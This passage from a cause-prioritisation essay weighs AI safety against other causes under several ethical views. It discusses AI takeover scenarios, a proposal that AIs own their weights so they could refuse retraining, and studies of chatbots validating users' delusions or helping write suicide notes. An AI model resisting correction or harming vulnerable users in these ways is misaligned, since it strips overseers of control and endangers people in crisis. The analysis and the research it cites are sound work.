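MacAskill's reply to her is more radical. He thinks AI safety was never mainly about extinction, because AIs that took control would still spread through space and the human species would probably continue. He gives a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. He would lower the second figure somewhat for events whose effects we can predict.

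MacAskill thinks that if AIs take control, the chance of humans surviving past 2100 is at least about 80%. Supporting everyone alive today would take about one part in ten trillion of the Solar System's resources, so a few AIs with a slight wish to keep people around would be enough. Tristan Katz, another commenter, thinks there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. This disagreement matters a great deal to Omar, whose loss from a takeover is much smaller if most people survive it and live well. It matters little to Ruth, because almost all the people Ruth counts would live later, and the AIs would decide whether and how they live.

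MacAskill also reported a small survey from the February 2026 meeting where AI safety leaders gave their risk estimates. Respondents ranked nine areas for a highly capable person who could work productively in any of them.

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
| 3 (tie) | AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
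| 3 (tie) | Governance after human-level AI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | The wellbeing and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate) |
| 9 | Space governance |

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warns that they were probably not typical even of those at the meeting. The ranking also combines judgements about how important each problem is and how neglected it is. MacAskill estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of power. Someone could therefore think AI takeover is the greater danger and still want the next talented person to work on concentration of power.

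The larger survey that collected those risk estimates found a similar pattern. Of its 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing takeovers by humans with AI, while the average answer slightly favoured fewer for preventing takeovers by misaligned AI. But several popular memos written for the meeting had argued for this shift, and some respondents had read them before answering. Although the two surveys are good evidence that opinion among these longtermists has moved, they only weakly support the shift itself.

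### How much is lost if AIs inherit the future?

An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would eliminate Ruth's whole future. AIs that killed or subdued humanity might build a civilisation with far more minds than humans would have had. If those minds have good lives, the total view counts them too, so the loss is only the difference in value between the future they create and the one humans would have created.

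How long Ruth should be willing to delay AI depends on the value of a future run by AIs. If the future lasts 10,000 years and would have no value if AIs ran it, she should accept a delay of up to 100 years to cut the risk by one percentage point. The table shows how this limit changes under other assumptions about that value.

| Value of an AI-run future, compared with a human-run one | Longest worthwhile delay |
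|---|---|
| 0% | 100 years |
| 50% | 50 years |
| 90% | 10 years |
| 99% | 1 year |
| 100% or more | None |

Some critics conclude that the usual case for delay isn't really utilitarian. It rests on the claim that an AI takeover would destroy nearly all future value, which requires assuming that the AIs won't be conscious, that they will have worse goals than humans, or that the human species matters for its own sake. A utilitarian can use either of the first two assumptions, but the critics see little published evidence for them and suspect that most people rely on the third. They add that everyone alive today will eventually die and be succeeded by others anyway. They see the deaths in a takeover as a reason to mourn those people, but not as a reason to think their successors must be human.

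*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the EA Forum, reaches a similar conclusion about the total view. It argues that most humans aren't utilitarians, so a human-run future may not aim for the greatest welfare either. It also argues that consciousness may be common among advanced minds, and that AIs will probably share many of our moral concepts, if not our preferences, because they learn from human writing. JKM (2026), in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, likewise accuses longtermists of quietly giving humans a special status.

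The best replies accept that AIs can matter as much as humans but dispute what the AIs would do. In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, one commenter argues that nearly all future value will come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, because deliberate effort can produce far more good from the same computing power than ordinary economic activity does by accident. Even a small group of humans with this aim could achieve a lot. If 10% of people want computing power to create good lives and the other 90% compete for land on Earth or beautiful stars, the 10% may buy most of the computing power cheaply. The commenter expects thoughtful humans to agree more with one another than with AIs, and guesses that two sincere attempts to create good experiences could easily differ a hundredfold in how much good they do.

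The essay's author replies that happiness counts the same whether someone creates it for themselves or for others. On this view, a vast population of moderately well-off AIs might contain more welfare than a few billion very rich humans. The commenter doubts that AIs would want good experiences for themselves, since current training mostly teaches them to bring about outcomes in the world.

Another commenter proposes a simple model in which a million possible value systems use human moral concepts, and humans and AIs each hold a random selection of them. Ruth is human, so the human selection is certain to include Ruth's values. If each selection contains 1,000 systems, the chance that the AIs' selection includes them is one in 1,000. This makes human control look a thousand times better, but only if values that differ slightly from Ruth's are worth nothing. If most of the million systems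 would produce fairly good lives, the advantage nearly disappears.

Two further considerations favour human control. If an AI seizes power, its training failed to teach it something its makers cared about, so its other values are probably worse than those of a typical AI. And humans who stay in control can study consciousness for a century and then hand resources to AIs with good values, whereas a takeover probably can't be undone. The second consideration depends on which humans are in control. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) argues that future AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. If so, a dictator who uses AI to rule the world forever might leave Ruth with less than an AI takeover would.

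Ruth could reasonably value an AI-run future well below one in which many people keep a say, and so count a takeover as an enormous loss. Even if the AI-run future were 99% as good, the missing 1% would be worth a trillion lives. But nobody has shown that an AI-run future would be worth close to nothing. MacAskill and Trammell define a near-worthless future as one with at most 0.1% of the best feasible value. If surviving futures average 10% of that value, an AI-run future would have to be at most a hundredth as good as that average to count as a failure to survive.

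The same reasoning applies to extinction by other causes. MacAskill and Trammell think that if only humans died out, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation, and they put the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about half. Mogensen doubts that another species would build one, because the kind of culture that accumulates knowledge over generations may have been an evolutionary accident. If he is right, an engineered pandemic that killed every human before AIs could sustain themselves would come closer to a total loss than an AI takeover would.

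*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes growing support for AIs succeeding humanity. *Eigenism* (2026) warns that utilitarians who believe AIs have moral standing might release rogue AIs to stop humans from keeping control. It proposes giving more weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to their community, so that a billion copies of one contented mind could not simply replace everyone else. To adopt this, Ruth would have to give up the total view, on which a happy copy adds as much welfare as a happy original.

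### Which work rises and which falls?

Near-term harm reduction drops the most from Omar's ranking to Ruth's because most of the harms it prevents are recoverable. An exception would be work that changes how later, more powerful systems behave. Within misuse prevention, stopping a pathogen that could kill everyone rises sharply, while stopping fraud or an ordinary cyberattack falls. A refuge for a few thousand survivors would save almost none of the people Omar counts, but it could be one of Ruth's most cost-effective options.

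Slowing AI development and researching takeover risk both become higher priorities if an AI-run future would be much worse than a human-run one. Governance that prevents a permanent dictatorship becomes a higher priority under a wider range of assumptions, because it could protect the quality of the future even if alignment turns out to be easy.

Ruth also has reason to fund work that Omar would hardly consider. *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends improving the character of AI systems and studying whether they are conscious, so that their interests count when people make lasting decisions about them. Other funders are less likely to support this work. As the danger becomes clearer, governments and people like Omar have their own reasons to pay for survival, but few of them will pay to improve the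 distant future.

MacAskill and Trammell warn that these fields may take years to produce anything useful, and that investing in them looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away. If AI research is automated in 2027, as in the earliest forecasts, a new research field would probably come too late. Ruth would then do more good by funding people who already know how to make a model safer or a seizure of power harder.

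## What follows from views centred on suffering, fairness or caution about risk?

Ruth gives happiness and suffering equal weight, adds up small benefits across billions of people, and accepts any gamble whose average result is good enough. Omar does the same, but only for people alive now. Many ethical views reject at least one of these judgments, and some lead to priorities that neither adviser would choose.

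### Preventing the worst futures

Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing misery over creating happiness. On some of these views, creating a happy person adds nothing of value, while creating a miserable one is bad. Others count new happy lives as good but give suffering extra weight.

If 99% of people in a vast future are very happy and 1% suffer just as intensely, Ruth, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, thinks that future is 98% as good as a perfect one, while someone who gives suffering 99 times the weight of happiness thinks it is no better than an empty universe.

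The main concern on these views is what *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls s-risks, futures with astronomical amounts of suffering, perhaps far more than in all of human history. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world stays as it is, and a 10% chance that a civilisation spreads through space and creates a million times as much suffering as exists today. If today's total is one unit, ending all suffering in the first future would reduce expected suffering by 0.1 units, while cutting the chance of the second from 10% to 9% would reduce it by 10,000. The million is made up, but any very large number gives the same ranking.

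Suffering-focused views therefore don't treat survival as the goal. One rough estimate from this school of thought gives civilisation an 80% to 93% chance of recovering from a nuclear war or pandemic and settling space anyway. Preventing such disasters makes the future somewhat larger and perhaps more peaceful, so it could raise or lower total suffering. A refuge that helps a few thousand survivors rebuild is one of Ruth's best options, but on this view it may do more harm than good, because the rebuilt civilisation might have worse values than ours.

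An AI takeover is different because the AIs would probably spread through space themselves. If they were indifferent to suffering, they might create sentient programs as workers, run detailed simulations of evolution, or torture minds to threaten a rival. An AI that cared about suffering would accept slightly less efficient methods to avoid it. Research on reducing takeover risk is therefore probably good on these views too.

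For views centred on suffering, the danger is that alignment almost succeeds. An AI that tries to create as many happy minds as possible, but misunderstands happiness, could create a vast number of miserable ones. An AI that cares about people is also easier to blackmail, since a rival can threaten to hurt them. An AI that faithfully obeys a cruel ruler could be worse than one with random goals.

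A suffering-focused funder would fund research on which alignment failures cause the most suffering and on how to prevent conflict and blackmail between AI systems. It would also prioritise keeping cruel or fanatical people from controlling powerful AI and preventing the lock-in of a narrow idea of whose suffering counts.

Most people reject the strictest version of this view because it implies that a painless end to humanity would be better than a flourishing world with a few miserable lives. Its defenders can reply that we also have duties to respect other people's plans, and nearly everyone wants humanity to continue. This is a good reason not to hasten extinction, but defenders who give it accept that suffering isn't all that matters. A milder version avoids the problem. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the mostly happy future is still 89% as good as a perfect one.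 But the priority of s-risks then depends much more on how likely terrible futures are, and nobody has good evidence about that.

### Counting animals and AI minds

Some people think welfare matters equally whether it belongs to a human, an animal or a machine. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy assumes a 90% chance that hens are sentient and, if they are, that their capacity for welfare averages 29% of a human's. Multiplying the two gives an expected capacity of 26% of a human's. If that ratio also holds for extreme misery, the worst suffering of four hens would outweigh the greatest wellbeing of one human.

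Counting animal suffering could make keeping humans in control bad rather than good. Billions of hens live in cages now, and a human civilisation that took factory farming to other planets might contain more misery than happiness. This risk favours AI control only if the AIs would treat animals better, which nobody can assume. It is a stronger reason to change how humans and AI systems treat animals before any values become locked in.

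AI minds could matter even more because there might be so many of them. If there were 1,000 for every human, and each had a 1% chance of being sentient, we should expect ten sentient AIs per human.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that some existing systems may already have wellbeing. It focuses on language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent with the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. On several leading theories, wanting something just means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If a life goes well when desires are satisfied, such an agent can have a good or bad life even if it isn't conscious.

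Many people will reject the last step because they think nothing can be good or bad for something that feels nothing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, shows how far apart opinions are. One respondent was more than 99.999% sure that there is no risk to AI welfare. Another listed the neglect of AI welfare among the three most serious AI risks, along with chemical and biological misuse.

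Someone who takes AI welfare seriously would fund research on which systems can suffer. Rethink Priorities has begun this research with a model that combines several theories of consciousness, and has made a first systematic estimate of how many digital minds might exist by 2050.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs legal ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power they need. It argues that an AI whose existence is secure has less reason to risk a violent takeover. But an AI with an inalienable right to its weights could refuse retraining, and one with bad goals would have resources to pursue them. Until researchers can reliably check an AI's goals, it would be safer to start with protections that still let humans correct it, such as storing retired models instead of deleting them.

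AI safety also faces stronger competition if animals count. Rethink Priorities found that campaigns against caging hens prevent more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as malaria nets. For Omar, $1 billion of AI safety work had to cut the risk of extinction by 0.005 percentage points to match the health charities. If Omar also counted living animals, the work would have to cut the risk by more than 0.05 points to match the hen campaigns, and even the optimistic 2022 calculation assumed a cut of only 0.03 points.

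This comparison probably overstates the campaigns' advantage, because the model leaves out diminishing returns and the campaigns might struggle to spend $1 billion well. If hens' capacity for welfare is only 1% to 4% of a human's, the campaigns are probably still better than nets, but by less than a factor of ten.

### Justifying choices to each person

According to contractualism, an act is wrong if we couldn't justify it to everyone it affects. T. M. Scanlon, its best-known defender, imagines a technician getting painful electric shocks in a television station during the World Cup final. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as his.

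Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply this idea to charity in Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. They measure a person's claim to help by how much it would improve that person's prospects. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Removing the danger to the 200 would save two lives in expectation, while removing hers would save half a life. A contractualist should probably still help Amy, because her claim is 50 times as strong as anyone else's.

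Mosquito nets substantially lower some people's risk of death, whereas most work on existential risk lowers everyone's risk by a tiny amount. On this view, future people have even weaker claims, because each possible person is extremely unlikely to be born.

Curran (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Longtermism and aggregation* while granting future people full claims. In one example, a philanthropist can either save ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death for 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but each person gains only a one-in-two-million chance of being saved.

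The donation will almost certainly save nobody, because an AI catastrophe would kill either all 100 million people or none of them. The philanthropist therefore can't justify the research to 50 people it would save. That justification would work if each person's risk were independent, because about 50 people would then survive as a result of the donation.

These examples use tiny risks, but many experts think everyone alive faces a risk of several per cent. Fischer and a co-author concede that AI work is the better choice if extinction is likely enough and the work reduces that risk enough. Curran argues that the starting risk matters much less than the size of the reduction. The table compares risk reductions for one person, using earlier estimates and a rough guess for nets.

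| | Cut in one person's risk of death (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A net for an especially vulnerable child | 0.3 |
| $5,000 for AI safety, on the 2022 assumption | 0.00000015 |
| $1 billion for AI safety, on the 2022 assumption | 0.03 |
| Gan's transfer of computing power to safety research, if the initial risk is 25% | 11 |

The last row is for the case in which losing control of AI would kill everyone. In that case, the people such a regulation protects have far stronger claims than a child who needs a net, but a donor with $1 billion still offers each person only a tenth of what a net offers the child. If the risk of extinction is 5%, the donor would have to remove 6% of that risk to match the net.

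The size of the budget matters because more money for AI safety strengthens everyone's claim, while more money for nets protects more children without strengthening any child's claim. If the 2022 assumption held for larger sums, $20 billion would cut each person's risk by 0.6 percentage points. A contractualist government with that budget might then have to choose AI safety, even though four million donors with $5,000 each should all buy nets.

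Some contractualists allow many weaker claims to outweigh a stronger one if they are close enough in strength. If a claim a tenth as strong is close enough, the $1 billion should go to AI safety, because on the 2022 assumption it saves about 2.5 million lives in expectation, compared with 220,000 through health charities. Curran tests closeness with the case of someone who sees a child choking across a dangerous road. That person should accept a tiny risk of death to save the child, so a claim against a tiny risk can't compete with a claim against near-certain death. This test rules out the AI research in the example with ten patients. It gives much less reason to reject a comparison between cuts in risk of 0.03 and 0.3 percentage points, since both are small.

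Contractualism doesn't clearly favour nets either if people's claims can't be added together. Suppose Mary will certainly die of a rare disease unless someone spends $1 billion on a cure. Her claim is over 300 times as strong as that of a child who needs a net, so a strict contractualist should save her instead of about 220,000 others. Letting the children's claims add up avoids this result, but it also makes it easier for AI safety to take priority over nets.

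Preventing natural disasters raises a similar problem. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing everyone in a city of 10 million. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but contractualism seems to require treating one dying patient instead. Curran replies that a government can justify a whole programme of disaster prevention because it will almost certainly save someone eventually. This reply is less useful for AI, since there may be only one transition to superintelligence, and a safety programme for it may fail or prove unnecessary.

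The preference for nets might not hold for small chances of extreme suffering. Fischer and a co-author think that lowering someone's chance of 50 years of torture from 0.02% to 0.01% may matter more than lowering another person's chance of dying from 20% to 10%. But they doubt that actual work on s-risks is likely enough to help anyone in this way.

They also consider whether victims of injustice should come first. If Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window but could use the repair money to save Carl from an agonising death, he should save Carl. Similarly, someone who lost a job because of a biased algorithm has a real complaint, but a child who will die without help may have a stronger one.

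*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the human right to life that states have a duty to regulate AI. This puts governance first without any need to compare donations. However, the same right supports using AI to improve health, so it doesn't settle how much risk a government should accept to get new medicines.

Animals pose a problem for contractualists because we can't justify our choices to them in the ordinary sense. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists the treatment of animals among the standard objections to Scanlon's theory. The same problem may arise for AI systems that can suffer but can't reason about principles.

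### Caution about risk

Many people would choose a 99% chance of saving ten people over a 1% chance of saving 1,200, even though the second option saves more lives on average (12 rather than 9.9). Rethink Priorities distinguishes three reasons for such caution. Someone may dislike the chance of making no difference or doing harm, may want above all to avoid the worst states of the world, or may distrust options whose odds are poorly known.

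Duffy modelled how these attitudes change the value of several projects. The projects included a riskier and a safer way to reduce existential risk, with effects lasting either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years. The scores are exponents of ten, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000. Negative scores mean the project is worse than doing nothing. Scores are best compared within a column, because units can differ between columns.

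| | No risk aversion | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst outcomes | Also strongly averse to unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier project, long effects | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Safer project, long effects | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Riskier project, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Safer project, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

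The riskier projects do badly in two columns because they might backfire. Even a slight aversion to making no difference makes them worse than doing nothing. The safer projects are still worth funding at a low level of this aversion, but not at a moderate one. Someone who would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up saving ten for certain should fund none of the four existential-risk projects. A risk-neutral person would need only a 1% chance.

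The table suggests that a cautious funder should prefer work that is unlikely to make things worse, though it doesn't cover particular AI projects and many of its inputs are guesses. Better protection against the theft of dangerous models probably qualifies. A campaign for a pause could backfire by pushing research into secret programmes, and some alignment research could speed up dangerous AI.

The two kinds of caution also have different implications for helping minds that might be sentient. In Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, one kind of risk aversion strengthens the case for helping insects and two others weaken it. The same would probably apply to AI welfare. Wanting to avoid the worst outcomes is a reason to protect AI systems that might be suffering, but people who worry more about wasting money have reason to help beings that almost certainly can suffer.

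*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that caution can also be a reason to divide money between projects. If two charities each have an independent 50% chance of success, even with only half the money, supporting both raises the chance of helping someone from 50% to 75%.

Aversion to making no difference is hard to defend when many people face the same choice. If 100,000 donors each choose to save ten people with 99% certainty, they save about 990,000. If each instead takes an independent 1% chance of saving 1,200, they save about 1.2 million and are almost certain to do better than the cautious donors. Because the cautious donors each want to make a difference personally, they save about 200,000 fewer people, or about two fewer per donor. The argument is weaker for extinction, since all the donors are trying to prevent the same event and may all fail together.

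Caution about the worst outcomes is easier to defend, because it concerns what happens to the world rather than who gets the credit. But it can lead someone who shares Ruth's view of what is valuable to a disturbing conclusion. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, compares a charity that prevents extinction with one that painlessly ends humanity. His model includes these possible futures:

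| | Probability if we do nothing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 |
| Mediocre, or shorter and happy | About 99% | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10^4 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 |

Each charity changes the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion. Preventing extinction makes both the happy and the miserable long futures slightly more likely. Since the happy one is 100 times as likely, preventing extinction is much better on average.

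Pettigrew then uses a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives bad outcomes extra weight. The rule replaces the probability p of getting at least a certain value with p^k, where a higher k means more caution. For k = 1.5, the weights of the best and worst futures are

*best: (0.00001)^1.5 ≈ 0.00000003*

*worst: 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1.5 ≈ 0.00000015*

The miserable future now has about five times the weight of the happy one, so preventing extinction looks worse than doing nothing, and hastening extinction looks better. Only moderate caution about risk is needed for this result. For example, someone with k = 1.5 would prefer a guaranteed 36 units of something good to a 50% chance of 100.

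Pettigrew argues that even people who like risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. He imagines a climber who must decide, without consulting the seven others in the group, whether to lead them up a dangerous slope. Most of the group would take the risk, but Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back because three of the eight would not. He doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction, and he leaves open whether the result counts against Ruth's view of value or against judging acts only by their consequences.

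Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that the leader should turn back to avoid seriously harming people without their consent, rather than to defer to the most cautious. They add that our choices affect who will exist and how cautious those people will be, so we can't simply consult future people's attitudes to risk.

Their most important objection is that extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. In Pettigrew's model, the charity that hastens extinction lowers the chance of a long miserable future by only about one part in 100,000. Work against permanent dictatorship or factory farming would only have to match that reduction to be better at any level of caution, because it doesn't lower the chance of a happy future. Trying to cause extinction would probably also involve war or other violence, which could make a miserable future more likely.

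## How do the harms AI already causes compare?

Funders who fear their money will make no difference can fund work on harms that are already happening. Joan lists five: chatbots that worsen mental illness, sexual deepfakes, scams, discrimination and lost jobs. There is good evidence that all five occur, but nobody has a reliable count of the people AI has hurt.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

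According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, OpenAI's figure for early 2026, that would be 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week. These figures count users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in its methods could change the estimates a lot.

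The documented cases are far fewer. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that users and their relatives or friends had sent to a support group. Raters with clinical experience found signs of delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm and nobody verified the accounts, so the study can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. A review of press coverage, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found at least three suicides or attempts in which family or clinicians thought a chatbot had played a part.

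Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 92% of the young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice find it somewhat or very helpful, though its researchers note that these ratings may reflect flattery more than good advice. The net effect on suicide could be positive or negative, but fixing the failures would be worthwhile either way.

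Companies can make their chatbots respond better to users in distress. OpenAI estimates that an update in October 2025 cut the share of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%. In difficult conversations about suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from an older one, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes a test in which the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis. Newer models were much less likely to encourage suicide outright or reinforce delusions, but most would still help write a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious.

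The same model can be much less safe outside its maker's own app. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions, 100 times each, through both the companies' apps and the programming interfaces (APIs) that outside developers use. The models directly answered the riskiest questions 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% through the APIs. Getting developers to add safeguards might therefore be a good use of a small grant. But all these studies measure what chatbots write, not how many deaths better answers prevent.

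### Deepfakes, scams, discrimination and jobs

The best evidence on sexual deepfakes comes from surveys. In 2025 the child-safety organisation Thorn published a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, in which 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. The true share could be higher, because victims may be ashamed to say so and some may not know. A US law passed in 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. That should limit how far the images spread, but it is too early to know whether fewer people make them.

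The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024. The total covers crimes with and without AI, and it leaves out losses that victims never reported. The evidence about what helps is better. In the cases it took on that year, the FBI's recovery team froze about two-thirds of the money before the criminals could withdraw it.

Discrimination is harder to count, because people rarely learn why software rejected them. In a lawsuit over age discrimination, the software company Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools, and nobody knows how many of those decisions were unfair. Researchers have had more success correcting individual systems. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm for choosing patients for extra care used past spending as a measure of need, although hospitals spent less on Black patients than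 on equally ill white patients. Changing what the algorithm predicted removed 84% of the bias.

US employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count misses jobs they never advertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records instead, and found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Some training programmes aimed at particular industries have raised poor workers' earnings substantially, but that was before AI began to change those industries.

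### Comparing a lost job with a lost life

Health economists compare illnesses with deaths by giving each condition a weight between 0, full health, and 1, as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study gives acute schizophrenia a weight of about 0.78. The median length of symptoms in the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied was four months. A psychotic episode that long costs

*0.78 × 4/12 ≈ 0.26 life-years*

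A suicide at 35, the median age in that sample, costs about 45 life-years, or as much as 170 such episodes.

Economists often measure the harm of losing a job by how people rate their own lives, because job loss isn't an illness. Suppose that being out of work lowers someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and that losing seven points for a year is as bad as losing one healthy year of life. If the 55,000 people who lost their jobs to AI all spent a year out of work, they would lose about 7,900 life-years, roughly the same as the loss from 175 suicides at age 35. Both conversion rates are assumptions, and doubling the first would double the total, while doubling the second would halve it.

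This scale leaves out some of what Joan cares about. A woman whom biased software rejects for a job may find a better one the next week and lose no life-years, but the employer has still wronged her. A deepfake that a classmate makes to humiliate a schoolgirl is just as degrading if she recovers quickly. The total is also the same whether 100 setbacks fall on 100 people or repeatedly on the same ten. A funder could give extra weight to harms that involve injustice, but some people think rights violations shouldn't be weighed against life-years at all.

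### How much more would present welfare have to count?

Nobody has published a cost per life-year for reducing AI's present harms, so this example uses made-up numbers. Suppose a $9 million programme of testing and legal pressure makes chatbots safer and prevents 100 suicides. If each person lives another 45 years, the programme saves 4,500 life-years at $2,000 each.

Present welfare needs extra weight only if preventing catastrophe saves life-years more cheaply. The break-even weight is

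*cost per life-year of reducing present harm ÷ cost per life-year of preventing catastrophe*

The table counts only people alive now and uses the estimates already discussed. The rows for experts and safety leaders use Lewis's assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of one year's risk.

| Assumption about preventing catastrophe | Cost per life-year | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, with a 1% risk | $37,000 | 0.05 |
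| Shulman and Thornley's whole package | $2,600 | 0.8 |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | $900 | 2.2 |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | $180 | 11 |
| AI safety leaders | $95 | 21 |
| The 2022 calculation for AI | $11 | 180 |

In the first two rows, the chatbot programme comes first even if Joan gives present welfare no extra weight. In the other rows, it comes first only if she counts a life-year lost to a chatbot as worth between 2 and 180 life-years lost in a catastrophe, depending on the row. Ordinary discounting can produce only the smaller of these weights. For example, a rate of 7% a year gives a factor of five if the catastrophe is 24 years away.

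Ruth would need far larger weights. The chatbot programme costs $90,000 per life saved. Using the experts' figure for rapid progress, preventing catastrophe costs Ruth $1,000 per life if the risk stays at 20% in every later century, and 50 cents if it soon falls to 0.01%. For the chatbot programme to break even, she would have to give each life it saves 90 times as much weight in the first case and 180,000 times as much in the second.

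Doubts about effectiveness change these weights as much as ethics does. The weight of 11 depends on Lewis's assumption about what $1 billion achieves. If that assumption is ten times too optimistic, the weight falls to 1.1, so a sceptic about safety research and someone who counts present welfare ten times as much can end up funding the same thing. But if the chatbot programme prevents ten suicides instead of 100, the weight rises to 110.

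Work on present harms has one practical advantage in that people can often see whether it succeeded. Suppose one idea in five works and each costs $10 million to carry out. A funder who can't tell which ones work pays $50 million per success. If a $1 million trial can show whether an idea works, the funder can test all five and carry out only the good one, for $15 million in total. Researchers can test some methods for reducing takeover risk on existing models, but nobody can run a trial of whether a method prevents a takeover.

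Joan's case is weaker when the chatbot programme is compared with health charities. Children who die of malaria are also alive now, so giving present welfare more weight strengthens the case for mosquito nets just as much as the case for the programme. At $58 to $92 per life-year, the health charities save 22 to 34 times as many life-years per dollar. To fund the programme first, Joan would need a reason to care more about harm that companies cause than about harm from disease. The programme could also use only a limited amount of money. At $90,000 per life, $1 billion would have to prevent about 11,000 suicides, more than a fifth of all those in the United States in 2023. Joan's case is therefore strongest for the first few million dollars.

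### The case for putting present harms first

Many people who put present harms first would object to this way of deciding. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously and agrees that future people matter, but it rejects a method that multiplies a small probability by a nearly endless future, because no present concern can outweigh the result.

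Loi and colleagues base part of their case on how the probability of an AI catastrophe is estimated. It comes from expert opinion about something that has never happened, not from repeated trials, as with a coin toss. They think that putting such opinions into a formula gives them unwarranted authority. They add that the formula gives more weight to dangers with short, simple chains of causes. Violations of human rights, for example, might weaken democracy, which might leave countries unable to cooperate against a later threat to everyone, but such a long chain is hard to model and so gets little attention.

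Loi and colleagues are just as concerned about accountability. They think people who treat superintelligence as inevitable stop asking what AI they want and who should be allowed to build it. They also think a focus on distant dangers suits AI companies, because a company can pay for safety research and appear responsible without changing the products that hurt people now. They would rather assess how a system affects people's rights before anyone uses it, involve those people in the decision, and investigate cases of discrimination and poor working conditions.

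Victims of present harms can also take a company to court, which nobody could do after an extinction. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in October 2026, along with five from private plaintiffs.

The remaining argument is about who bears the harm. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, find that researchers who focus on present harms tend to prioritize disadvantaged people, while those who focus on alignment tend to seek the greatest good for the greatest number. Some researchers who focus on present harms suspect that extinction worries the powerful because it is one of the few AI harms that would reach them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint on behalf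 of poorer countries, where people already suffer from disinformation and exploitation while richer countries discuss the end of the world.

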